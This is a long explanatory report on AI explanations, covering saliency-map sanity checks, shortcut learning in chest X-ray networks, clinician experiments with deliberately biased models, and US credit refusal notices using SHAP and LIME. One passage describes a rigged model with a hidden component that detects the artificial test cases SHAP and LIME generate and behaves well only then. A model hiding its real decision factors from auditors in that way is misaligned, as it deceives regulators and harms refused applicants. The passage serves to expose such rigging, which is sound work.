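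Grad-CAM passed this test, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much each pixel affects the score. Guided Backpropagation also traces the score back to the pixels but discards negative values along the way. It failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, failed too. A doctor using either of the failed methods could have seen the same reassuring picture from a network that couldn't read X-rays.

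In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorise them, so it was right about more than 95% of its training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. For a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. The paper gives the example of a heat map that stays the same after diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random. Such a heat map can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

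The failed maps look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird". Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, produced maps that still showed the bird after the scrambling. However, the scores showing which pixels counted for or against the answer no longer correlated with those in the original maps. Someone comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed the change.

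Selvaraju and colleagues had promoted Guided Grad-CAM for its fine detail, and in their experiments it helped untrained people identify the stronger of two networks that made identical predictions. Evidently, an explanation can help users and still fail a basic test of faithfulness.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the scrambling test depends on the task. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object, since there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. This is a fair defence of Guided Backpropagation, at least for some tasks.

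Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A program that scattered bright spots at random would pass, because its maps would always change. Grad-CAM's result rules out one serious fault, but its maps could still be wrong about a particular X-ray.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The deletion test, which applies erasure to pixels, comes closer to answering that question. If the map is faithful, the network's score should fall quickly as researchers blank out the highlighted area.

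Testing a heat map by blacking out the area it highlights can mislead, because an X-ray with a blacked-out patch looks unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a network gives a 90% probability of pneumonia, and this drops to 40% when researchers black out the highlighted patch of lung. If blacking out a patch of the same size anywhere else lowers the probability to 45%, the black square itself caused most of the fall, so the fall is weak evidence for the map.

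A related test keeps only the highlighted pixels and checks whether the network can still make the diagnosis. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) applied it to chest X-rays. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, and a random selection of pixels scored 0.683. Only two methods, both versions of integrated gradients, beat the random selection. Random pixels probably outscored Grad-CAM because they are scattered over the whole chest and so preserve more of the picture than one solid patch does, not because they explain the network better.

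The paper advises caution with this measure because its rankings disagreed with how focused and understandable the maps looked. That is a poor reason, since an understandable map can be false. A better reason is that the measure gave random pixels a high score.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by replacing the highlighted area with the same area from another X-ray. They also need to replace randomly chosen areas, to measure how much of the effect comes from the replacement itself.

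### Shortcuts in X-ray networks

Researchers have had more success using heat maps to find shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the National Institutes of Health images. This difference is so large that ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

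A network trained on both sets of images had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower within each source, where identifying the hospital doesn't help because all the patients come from the same one. It was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the National Institutes of Health.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two sources.

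| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / National Institutes of Health | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, the networks improved on familiar hospitals and got worse at the unfamiliar one. A lab that tested only on its own images would have chosen the network in the last row, which did worst in Indiana.

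Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. Heat maps showed that one of its clues was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the tokens would not have hidden the source, because other parts of the image also gave it away. When the researchers divided images from the National Institutes of Health into 49 areas, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. They suspect that this is due to subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images.

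When a model relies on a shortcut that is present across the whole image, including the lungs, a faithful heat map might highlight the lungs and falsely reassure a doctor.

Networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays were a more extreme case. Several teams reported such networks, but they had often taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on new images from the training sources but fell to between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from other hospitals. The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, and the image edges.

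DeGrave and colleagues then tested what the maps suggested by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the positive image fell by a factor of about 280, a much larger change than random swaps of the same size produced. The predicted probability was still above 98%, so the marker was not the only feature that affected the output. Because the test used patches from real X-rays and compared the result with random swaps, it gives much stronger evidence than covering the marker with a black square would have.

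The poor scores at other hospitals showed, without any explanation, that something was wrong, and the heat maps helped show what it was. But testing at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that exists everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that has learned to detect the tube could score well at every hospital but miss the condition in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that explanation should be a prerequisite for using such networks on patients. Their study is a good argument for this, provided that the explanation comes with an experiment like theirs.

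The problem has persisted since the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) calls shortcuts a major reason so few of the COVID-19 models were fit for clinical use, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help. It offers software for checking a collection of X-rays before anyone trains a network on it. A developer could use the software to find a suspicious marker without having to explain a network.

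### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

Another way to judge heat maps is by whether they highlight what a radiologist would. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and a separate group outlined the same images to show how closely experts agree.

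The main score is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. A more lenient score is based only on whether the brightest point of the heat map falls inside the radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its overlap was still 27% worse on average than that of the second group of radiologists, and 76% worse for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places at once, perhaps partly because its grid is coarse. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it did 56% better than the radiologists.

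However, these scores measure plausibility, not explanation accuracy. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia entirely from the metal token. A faithful heat map would highlight the token and score zero against a radiologist's outline of the diseased lung, while an unfaithful map that highlighted the lung would score well. A program that copied the radiologist's outline would get a perfect score even if it had no connection to the network.

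The results for medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show how hard a low score is to interpret. The network was very good at telling which patients had a device, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The map may have been wrong about what the network used, or it may have correctly shown that the network relied on something else, such as the type of X-ray that hospitals take of very ill people. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the network or the heat map is at fault.

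Agreement with radiologists is the right test if a hospital wants software that shows where a lesion is. The location is then part of the output, so the score measures decision accuracy. Using the same score to judge an explanation causes confusion. *Saliency-Bench* (2025), a more recent set of tests, still requires heat maps both to highlight what influenced the prediction and to match human reasoning, which no map can do when the network relies on a shortcut.

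### An experiment with biased models

Even a faithful heat map does little for a patient unless it changes what the doctor does. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

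Each clinician was due to see nine cases. The first two came without AI, to measure how accurate the clinicians were by themselves. The next six came with AI estimates, three from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a heat map alongside each AI estimate.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density, a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these flaws to be obvious, because the maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the illness. The researchers expected clinicians to notice and disregard the model.

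The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with each kind of help.

| | AI estimate alone | AI estimate with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, and that difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than with no AI. The 1.5 points that heat maps added with the sound model could also easily be due to chance.

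The loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses the patients did not have. Some, looking at a map that highlighted bones, diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

The maps for the biased models seem to have been faithful, so they would have satisfied NIST's Explanation Accuracy principle. But to benefit from a map, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted the bones, remember that bones lose density with age, and work out that the model was estimating age. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could have systematic biases based on patients' demographics. Someone who doesn't suspect a bias may think the highlighted bones are just a software quirk.

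The experiment has limits. It was an online survey, the participants' median age was only 34, and specialists such as radiologists might have understood the maps better. In a real hospital, a clinician could also order another test. However, the participants had most of the information available in a real case, and the flaws were larger than an ordinary faulty model would probably show.

DeGrave and colleagues had drawn the right conclusion from similar pictures. They were searching for faults, had many images from each source, and could alter an image and run the network again, whereas a clinician in the survey had one X-ray and a patient to diagnose. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025), a checklist for software that supports medical decisions, recommends using explanations of a model's overall behaviour to look for systematic bias. Heat maps seem better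 suited to that than to warning a busy doctor about a single patient.

### Explanations and over-reliance

The same problem occurs outside medicine and with other kinds of explanation. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people do three kinds of task with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the system did better than either alone, but explanations did not add to this gain. They made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

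Earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only where the AI system alone was more accurate than both the person and the team. This is weak evidence that explanations help people judge a system's answers, because anything that makes people accept more answers from an accurate system can improve their decisions. Suppose a system gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. They accept 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones, so they make 6 more correct decisions, although the explanation has not helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. If the system got only 30 right, the same explanation would lead them to make 4 fewer correct decisions.

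Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* On average, people working with an AI system scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever was better alone. The teams did better than the people alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A likely reason for the losses is that people sometimes overrule a system that is right, whereas Jabbour's clinicians followed one that was wrong. A useful explanation would have to reduce both mistakes.

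Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update on generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In studies that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, this time by 0.35 standard deviations.

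*AutoAnalysis* also found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations, and the difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). This is the most favourable result for explanations in the recent research, but the gain is measured against people working alone, and deferring more to a capable system could be enough to produce it. The paper reports no similar link between explanations and teams that outperform both the person and the AI working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the comparison is exploratory and can't establish cause, since the studies with explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

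### Recent studies of explanations for X-rays

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) asked 33 doctors and medical students to rate eight kinds of explanation, as well as no explanation, from 1 to 5. Heat maps scored 2.73 for understandability, lower than the 3.24 for no explanation. The participants also thought that heat maps slowed them down. They preferred a box around the diseased area together with a written report, which scored 4.18.

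Half of the AI diagnoses in this study were wrong, and the participants trusted about half of the wrong ones. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses. Even with the box and report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. The study had few participants and only one right and one wrong AI diagnosis for each kind of explanation, so the ranking could reflect which X-rays were paired with which explanation.

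Even so, the preference for a box and a report makes sense. "Fluid at the base of the left lung" is a claim about the patient that a doctor can check against the X-ray. It justifies the diagnosis whether or not the network used the fluid. Wagner and Schlippe made some of their examples by adding a report to an existing X-ray, so we can't determine from the ratings whether such reports are faithful.

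Written explanations also did well in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), in which radiologists wrote reports with an AI model's help. Those who saw its full written reasoning rated it about half a point higher than those who saw only a list of findings, and were more confident in their conclusions. But these ratings don't measure accuracy, and the radiologists had often reached the same conclusion as the model. They also rated the statement that the AI had not biased them towards wrong conclusions, which Jabbour's results suggest people are poorly placed to judge about themselves.

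Some evidence links heat maps to better diagnoses. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study by Cabitza and colleagues of software that diagnoses fractured vertebrae from X-rays and explains its output mainly with heat maps. Clinicians became more accurate and more confident, especially the experienced ones, while less experienced users found the software more demanding. The improvement came from the software as a whole, so the heat maps may account for only part of it. The difference between users is plausible, because someone who knows what a fracture looks like can check whether the map highlights one.

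### Whether better methods would help

People who favour explanation can reply that this evidence discredits only particular methods. A heat map shows which part of the X-ray influenced the classifier, but the doctor has to guess which feature there mattered. A better method might identify that feature. The 2025 survey reports a study in which 12 radiology residents compared heat maps with counterfactual explanations and understood the classifier's decisions significantly better with the counterfactuals.

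DeGrave and colleagues did something similar when they trained another network to turn COVID-negative X-rays into images that looked positive, and the reverse. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also added and removed markers and altered the image borders. These pictures showed what the shortcut was as well as where it appeared. For the model that wrongly treated signs of old age as evidence of pneumonia, a counterfactual might show the same lungs with denser bones and a much lower estimate. A clinician could see the problem without interpreting any colours.

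The reply is reasonable, but it could excuse any failure, because someone can always blame the method. Supporting it would require an experiment like Jabbour's in which the new explanations help clinicians accept good advice from a sound model and reject bad advice from a biased one. The study of the 12 residents instead measured how well they understood the classifier, and Jabbour's clinicians might have claimed to understand the heat maps too.

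Hospitals can check for bias without waiting for such an experiment. Jabbour wants researchers to look for biased behaviour before anyone uses a model on patients. To test the model biased by age, a hospital could collect X-rays of people over 80 with healthy lungs and count how many the model labels as pneumonia. This test doesn't require an explanation of the model's output, but someone has to think of checking age, and many heat maps that highlight bones would be a good reason to do so.

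## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A US lender that refuses someone credit must give that person its reasons. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to stop lenders from discriminating against women. It later extended the act to race, religion, age and other characteristics, and in 1976 it gave refused applicants a right to an explanation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B and in an official interpretation of it.

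### What the notice must contain

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it can give its reasons immediately or tell her that she may ask for them. If she asks within 60 days, it has 30 days to answer. The statute requires the answer to contain "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

Regulation B requires lenders to give their principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't simply write that the applicant missed its qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but a lender that uses a scoring system must include every factor that was a principal reason.

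The reasons must also come from the stage at which the applicant failed. If a computer scores the applicant too low, the lender has to name factors in the score. If the applicant passes that stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the computer also used those facts. The same standard therefore applies to people and machines. A person might break the rule without knowing, because people can sincerely give false reasons, as the shoppers did when they explained why they preferred a jam they had rejected.

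Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it, along with the main factors that lowered it. The lender must still give its own reasons for the refusal, which may be different. For example, an applicant's score might be low because of missed payments, while the lender refused her because of something that isn't in her credit file.

### A true reason that the applicant may not understand

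In the CFPB's example, a scoring system marks an applicant down for the age of her car. The lender must then give "age of automobile" as a reason, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain the connection or say whether the car was too old or too new. It may also write "length of residence", though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer.

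In NIST's terms, the rule puts the Explanation Accuracy principle ahead of the Meaningful principle. The applicant may not understand why the lender mentioned her car, but she can check whether it recorded the right one, or try a lender that doesn't ask about cars. If the lender had written "insufficient income" because it sounded more sensible, she would have understood the explanation, but she might have spent a year looking for a better-paid job when her income wasn't the reason she was refused.

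The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements and the proper use* (2023), a circular for the agencies that enforce the law, applied the rule to AI. In one of its examples, an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession. The notice probably could not give "insufficient projected income" as the reason, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to name the kind of shop or goods, rather than just write "purchasing history". In 2008, before the current AI boom, the Federal Trade Commission made allegations in a similar case, that CompuCredit had limited customers' credit for shopping at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

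A lender that gives the wrong reason for a refusal breaks the rule even if the refusal was correct. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 60% of applicants in a certain profession will default, and a trial confirms the figure. The lender has a good justification for refusing them, but it breaks the rule if its notices give low income as the reason when the model did not use income. Conversely, a lender with a very inaccurate model can satisfy the rule by naming the factors the model used, although other laws may forbid using some of them.

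This is stricter than the view of Babic and colleagues, who would trust a reliable decision that can be justified even if nobody can explain it. US courts and Congress have described two purposes for the notice. It discourages discrimination, because lenders know they must explain themselves, and it helps applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes in their records. A respectable reason that had nothing to do with the decision would serve neither purpose, which is a good argument for the stricter rule.

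### Models that the lender cannot explain

In an earlier circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB said that lenders could not use models for credit decisions if the models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand their own methods was no defence.

In an endnote, the CFPB said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It said lenders would have to check that the approximations were accurate, which might be impossible with less interpretable models. The circular did not specify a test or a required level of accuracy. High average accuracy might not be enough, because the law gives each applicant a right to the reasons for a refusal and, as Rudin objected, nobody can tell which people got a wrong explanation.

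A lender can avoid this problem by using a readable model, such as the sum of curves that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records, but the lender still has to decide which factors count as the principal reasons.

### How SHAP turns a prediction into reasons

The official interpretation describes two ways to choose the reasons, both suited to a scorecard, which awards points for each factor. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for a group of other applicants and reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. The group can be everyone who applied or only those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either method.

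A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so the lender needs another way to divide up its output. SHAP does this with Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over every joining order. The formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of factor i, and n is the number of factors. The sum covers every set S of factors that does not contain i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have values from the comparison group. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i.

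Suppose a model calculates an applicant's risk by taking half her debt, measured as a percentage of her income, and subtracting twice her years of credit history. An applicant with debt equal to 50% of her income and 2 years of history has a risk of 25 − 4 = 21. The average applicant has 40% debt and 9 years of history, which gives 20 − 18 = 2. SHAP has to attribute part of the 19-point difference to debt and the rest to credit history.

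If debt joins first, the model combines the applicant's debt with the average history and returns 25 − 18 = 7, which is 5 more than the average of 2. If history joins first, the model returns 20 − 4 = 16, and adding debt again raises the result by 5, to 21. Each order has a weight of ½, so the Shapley value of debt is 5. The same calculation gives 14 for history, and the two values add up to 19.

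With a weighted sum like this one, there is a shortcut. Each factor's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant and the group average:

- **Debt:** 0.5 × (50 − 40) = 5
- **History:** −2 × (2 − 9) = 14

### One refusal with two top reasons

Now the lender compares the same applicant with people who only just passed. These people also average 9 years of history, but their debt is only 20%.

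| Comparison group | Average debt and history | Risk added by debt | Risk added by history | Top reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40%, 9 years | 5 | 14 | Credit history |
| Applicants who just passed | 20%, 9 years | 15 | 14 | Debt |

The top reason has changed, although the model, the applicant and the decision are the same. The official interpretation allows both answers, because the table's rows correspond to the two comparisons the interpretation describes. For a weighted sum, SHAP gives exactly the same results as those comparisons, except that here a high number is bad.

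The difference does little harm if the lender lists both factors. But if a model uses 20 factors and the notice has room for four, a factor might be listed under one comparison and left out under the other. A lender could also choose the comparison that leaves out a factor it would rather not mention. Suppose 9 in 10 of the toy lender's applicants lived in listed postcodes and hardly any had a late payment. Comparing the refused woman with all applicants would make her late payment the top reason, while comparing her with those who just passed would make her postcode the top reason.

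Both rows are accurate, but they compare the woman with different groups. She stands out for her short history when compared with the average applicant, but slightly more for her debt when compared with people who barely got a loan. The second comparison seems more useful to someone who wants to be accepted next time. A notice would be easier to understand if it named the comparison group, but the official interpretation does not require this.

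She can't tell from either ranking how much has to change. Suppose the lender accepts anyone with a risk of −8 or lower, the average for those who just passed. If she paid off all her debt, her risk would be −4 and the lender would refuse her again. It would also refuse her if she kept the debt and waited until she had 9 years of history, because her risk would be 7. She could qualify with no debt and 4 years of history. A counterfactual explanation might include those figures, but a notice that lists "debt" and "length of credit history" satisfies the rule without them.

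### When methods disagree

A lender could also use LIME, whose answer can differ completely from SHAP's.

Suppose another model adds 20 points of risk if debt is above 40% of income, and subtracts 1 point for each year of credit history. An applicant with debt at 50% of income and 5 years of history scores 20 − 5 = 15. If LIME's altered copies of her details all have debts between 45% and 55% of income, every copy gets the same 20 points. LIME therefore gives debt a weight of zero, which leaves credit history as the only factor in its explanation. SHAP might compare her with people whose debts are all below 40% of income and who have 8 years of history on average. Their average risk score is −8, and SHAP attributes 20 points of the difference to debt and 3 to history.

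LIME correctly indicates that a small change in debt would make no difference. But if the lender accepts anyone who scores 0 or below, this applicant was refused because of her debt. Without the 20 points for debt she would have scored −5 and passed, whereas 3 more years of history would only have lowered her score to 12. A notice based on LIME would therefore leave out the principal reason for the refusal.

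Such conflicts seem to be common. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites research in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed. How often two methods agree depends partly on what the researchers count as agreement. One method might rank the top four factors as debt, history, income and recent applications, and another as history, debt, income and job. They share three factors out of four, but only income is in the same position. For a refusal notice, it matters most whether the methods list the same factors.

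Disagreement between LIME and SHAP proves that at least one explanation is wrong only if both methods answer the same question. A lender can't assume they do, because LIME's answer depends on how much its altered copies differ from the applicant's data, and SHAP's depends on the comparison group. The lender could test each explanation by changing the factor it names and running the model again, as above.

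### Two requirements for a robust explanation

Usually nobody knows the correct explanation of a black box's output, so researchers can't simply mark a method's answers right or wrong. In August 2025 Schuster and Boge proposed judging explanations by their consistency instead. They set two requirements:

- **Explanation method robustness:** a single method should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones.
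- **Explanatory robustness:** different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation for the same case, and they should not agree when they are explaining different cases.

A method has to pass the test of its own consistency before its agreement with other methods counts for anything. Schuster and Boge write the first half of this test as

if d′(zᵢ, zⱼ) < ε, then d(X(zᵢ), X(zⱼ)) < δ

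Each z is a case (an input and its output), and X(z) is its explanation. The distance between two cases is d′, and the distance between their explanations is d. The limits ε and δ, which depend on the context, set how close counts as similar. Schuster and Boge also allow for exceptions, because two quite different applicants can be refused credit for the same reason.

Schuster and Boge cite a study that tested many explanation methods and found that none fully met the requirement that similar cases get similar explanations. Methods that use a model's gradients came closer than methods such as LIME, which use only its inputs and outputs. Some heat maps failed the requirement that different models get different explanations, because they stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network.

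Even a method that passes can produce unstable notices. In the comparison with people who just passed, debt added 15 and history 14 for the applicant with 50% debt. For someone with the same history and 47% debt, debt adds 13.5 and history still adds 14. The Shapley values barely differ, as they should for such similar people, but the top reason changes from debt to history, so a lender that reports only one reason would give the two applicants different reasons.

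Schuster and Boge present their requirements as necessary for trust, and acknowledge that consistent explanations can still be false. Their paper is conceptual and contains no new experiments, so it remains unclear how often explanations that meet both requirements are correct. The requirements are most useful for rejecting explanations. For example, a lender should not send applicants reasons that change whenever it reruns the software.

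### Explanations that a lender has rigged

A dishonest lender could make its explanations consistent and false. Slack and colleagues designed an attack on both SHAP and LIME in which a model behaves well only when it detects the artificial test cases these methods use. SHAP is vulnerable because its test cases mix the applicant's details with other people's. The mix might describe an impossible person, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history, and a hidden component can learn to detect such cases.

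A rigged model of this kind might satisfy much of what Schuster and Boge ask for. LIME and SHAP could both attribute refusals to late payments, and similar applicants would get similar explanations. The methods would agree because the hidden component had distorted both methods' results in the same way.

An investigator has a better chance of detecting unstated reasons for refusal by comparing real applications. If people with the same debts, income and payment history get different decisions depending on where they live, late payments can't be the only reason for the refusals, regardless of the SHAP values. A regulator can demand the records needed for this comparison.

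### The law since May 2025

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports that the CFPB gave general reasons for the withdrawals (NCLC, 2025). The CFPB wanted to issue guidance only where that would reduce the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. It did not criticise what any document said about the law.

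The withdrawal left the statute, Regulation B and the official interpretation unchanged. Lenders must still name the factors they actually considered or scored, and the rule makes no exception for complex models. But lenders no longer have official statements that a model's complexity doesn't excuse them from this duty and that they should be careful to check post-hoc explanations. A court can still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive.

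A larger change came on 22 April 2026, when the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new rule removes the "effects test". Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could be illegal if it harmed one protected group, such as people of one race, much more than others, unless the lender had a legitimate business need it could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The rule took effect on 21 July. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms that the requirements for refusal notices stayed the same.

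The change nevertheless makes an accurate notice less useful as evidence of discrimination. Suppose an applicant learns that her postcode decided her case and finds that the lender's list covers mostly Black neighbourhoods. Before July 2026, she could have based a claim under Regulation B on that pattern. Now she would have to show that the lender designed or applied the list intending to disadvantage people because of their race, and a notice that reads "postcode" doesn't show intent. She may have other options, since the NCLC points out that the Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects for mortgages, and that some state laws allow them for other loans.

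The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington to challenge the rule, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center represents the Massachusetts plaintiffs, so it is not neutral.

On 1 May 2026 the CFPB also reduced the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans. Lenders no longer have to record the reasons for refusals, among other items. The change removes data that could have shown whether a lender gave different reasons to similar businesses, but it doesn't affect the notices.

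PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a warning from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. It also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show a refused applicant all the data that the AI used, and let her correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). This would help an applicant whose file lists the wrong car, but it is a poor substitute for the principal reasons, because a list of 200 correct facts would not show her which three led to the refusal.

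### How banks should check their models

The refusal notice protects the applicant, and its rules do not require the lender's predictions to be correct. Federal bank supervisors address the accuracy of predictions in separate guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve and two other supervisors jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011.

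The guidance describes two ways to validate a model, in addition to ongoing monitoring. The first, a review of conceptual soundness, examines the model's design, assumptions and data. If the theory behind a model is hard to assess, the bank might use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The second, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened.

Outcomes analysis and a review of the model's design can each find faults that the other misses. For a credit model, outcomes analysis is largely limited to people who received loans. A design review might reveal that the model relies on something absurd, as the pneumonia model did with asthma. But a model with a sensible design can still predict badly, and only a comparison with real defaults would show this. The Federal Reserve also warns that a sound and accurate model can be very risky if a bank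 uses it for the wrong purpose. London made the same point about medical AI.

Explanation matters less here than in Regulation B. Interpretability measures are one optional check on whether a model works, and "model risk" means the risk of adverse financial consequences. A bank could therefore use SHAP to satisfy itself that its model is sensible without proving that the SHAP values are accurate enough to use in any particular applicant's notice.

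Unlike the rule on notices, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, though they can act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't count simple arithmetic as a model, so it probably doesn't cover the toy lender's two-part rule.

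Generative AI and AI agents are also outside its scope because the supervisors consider them new and rapidly changing. A bank that lets an AI agent decide on loans has to work out for itself how to test the agent, but it must still tell every refused applicant which factors decided her case.

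## A refused phone contract and the European right to an explanation

The US rule on refusal notices applies only to credit. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people seek an explanation for many kinds of automated decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain, in a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

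The case depended on two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. A company may make such a decision if, for example, it needs to do so to conclude a contract, but the person can then give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

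### A refusal that did not fit the rating

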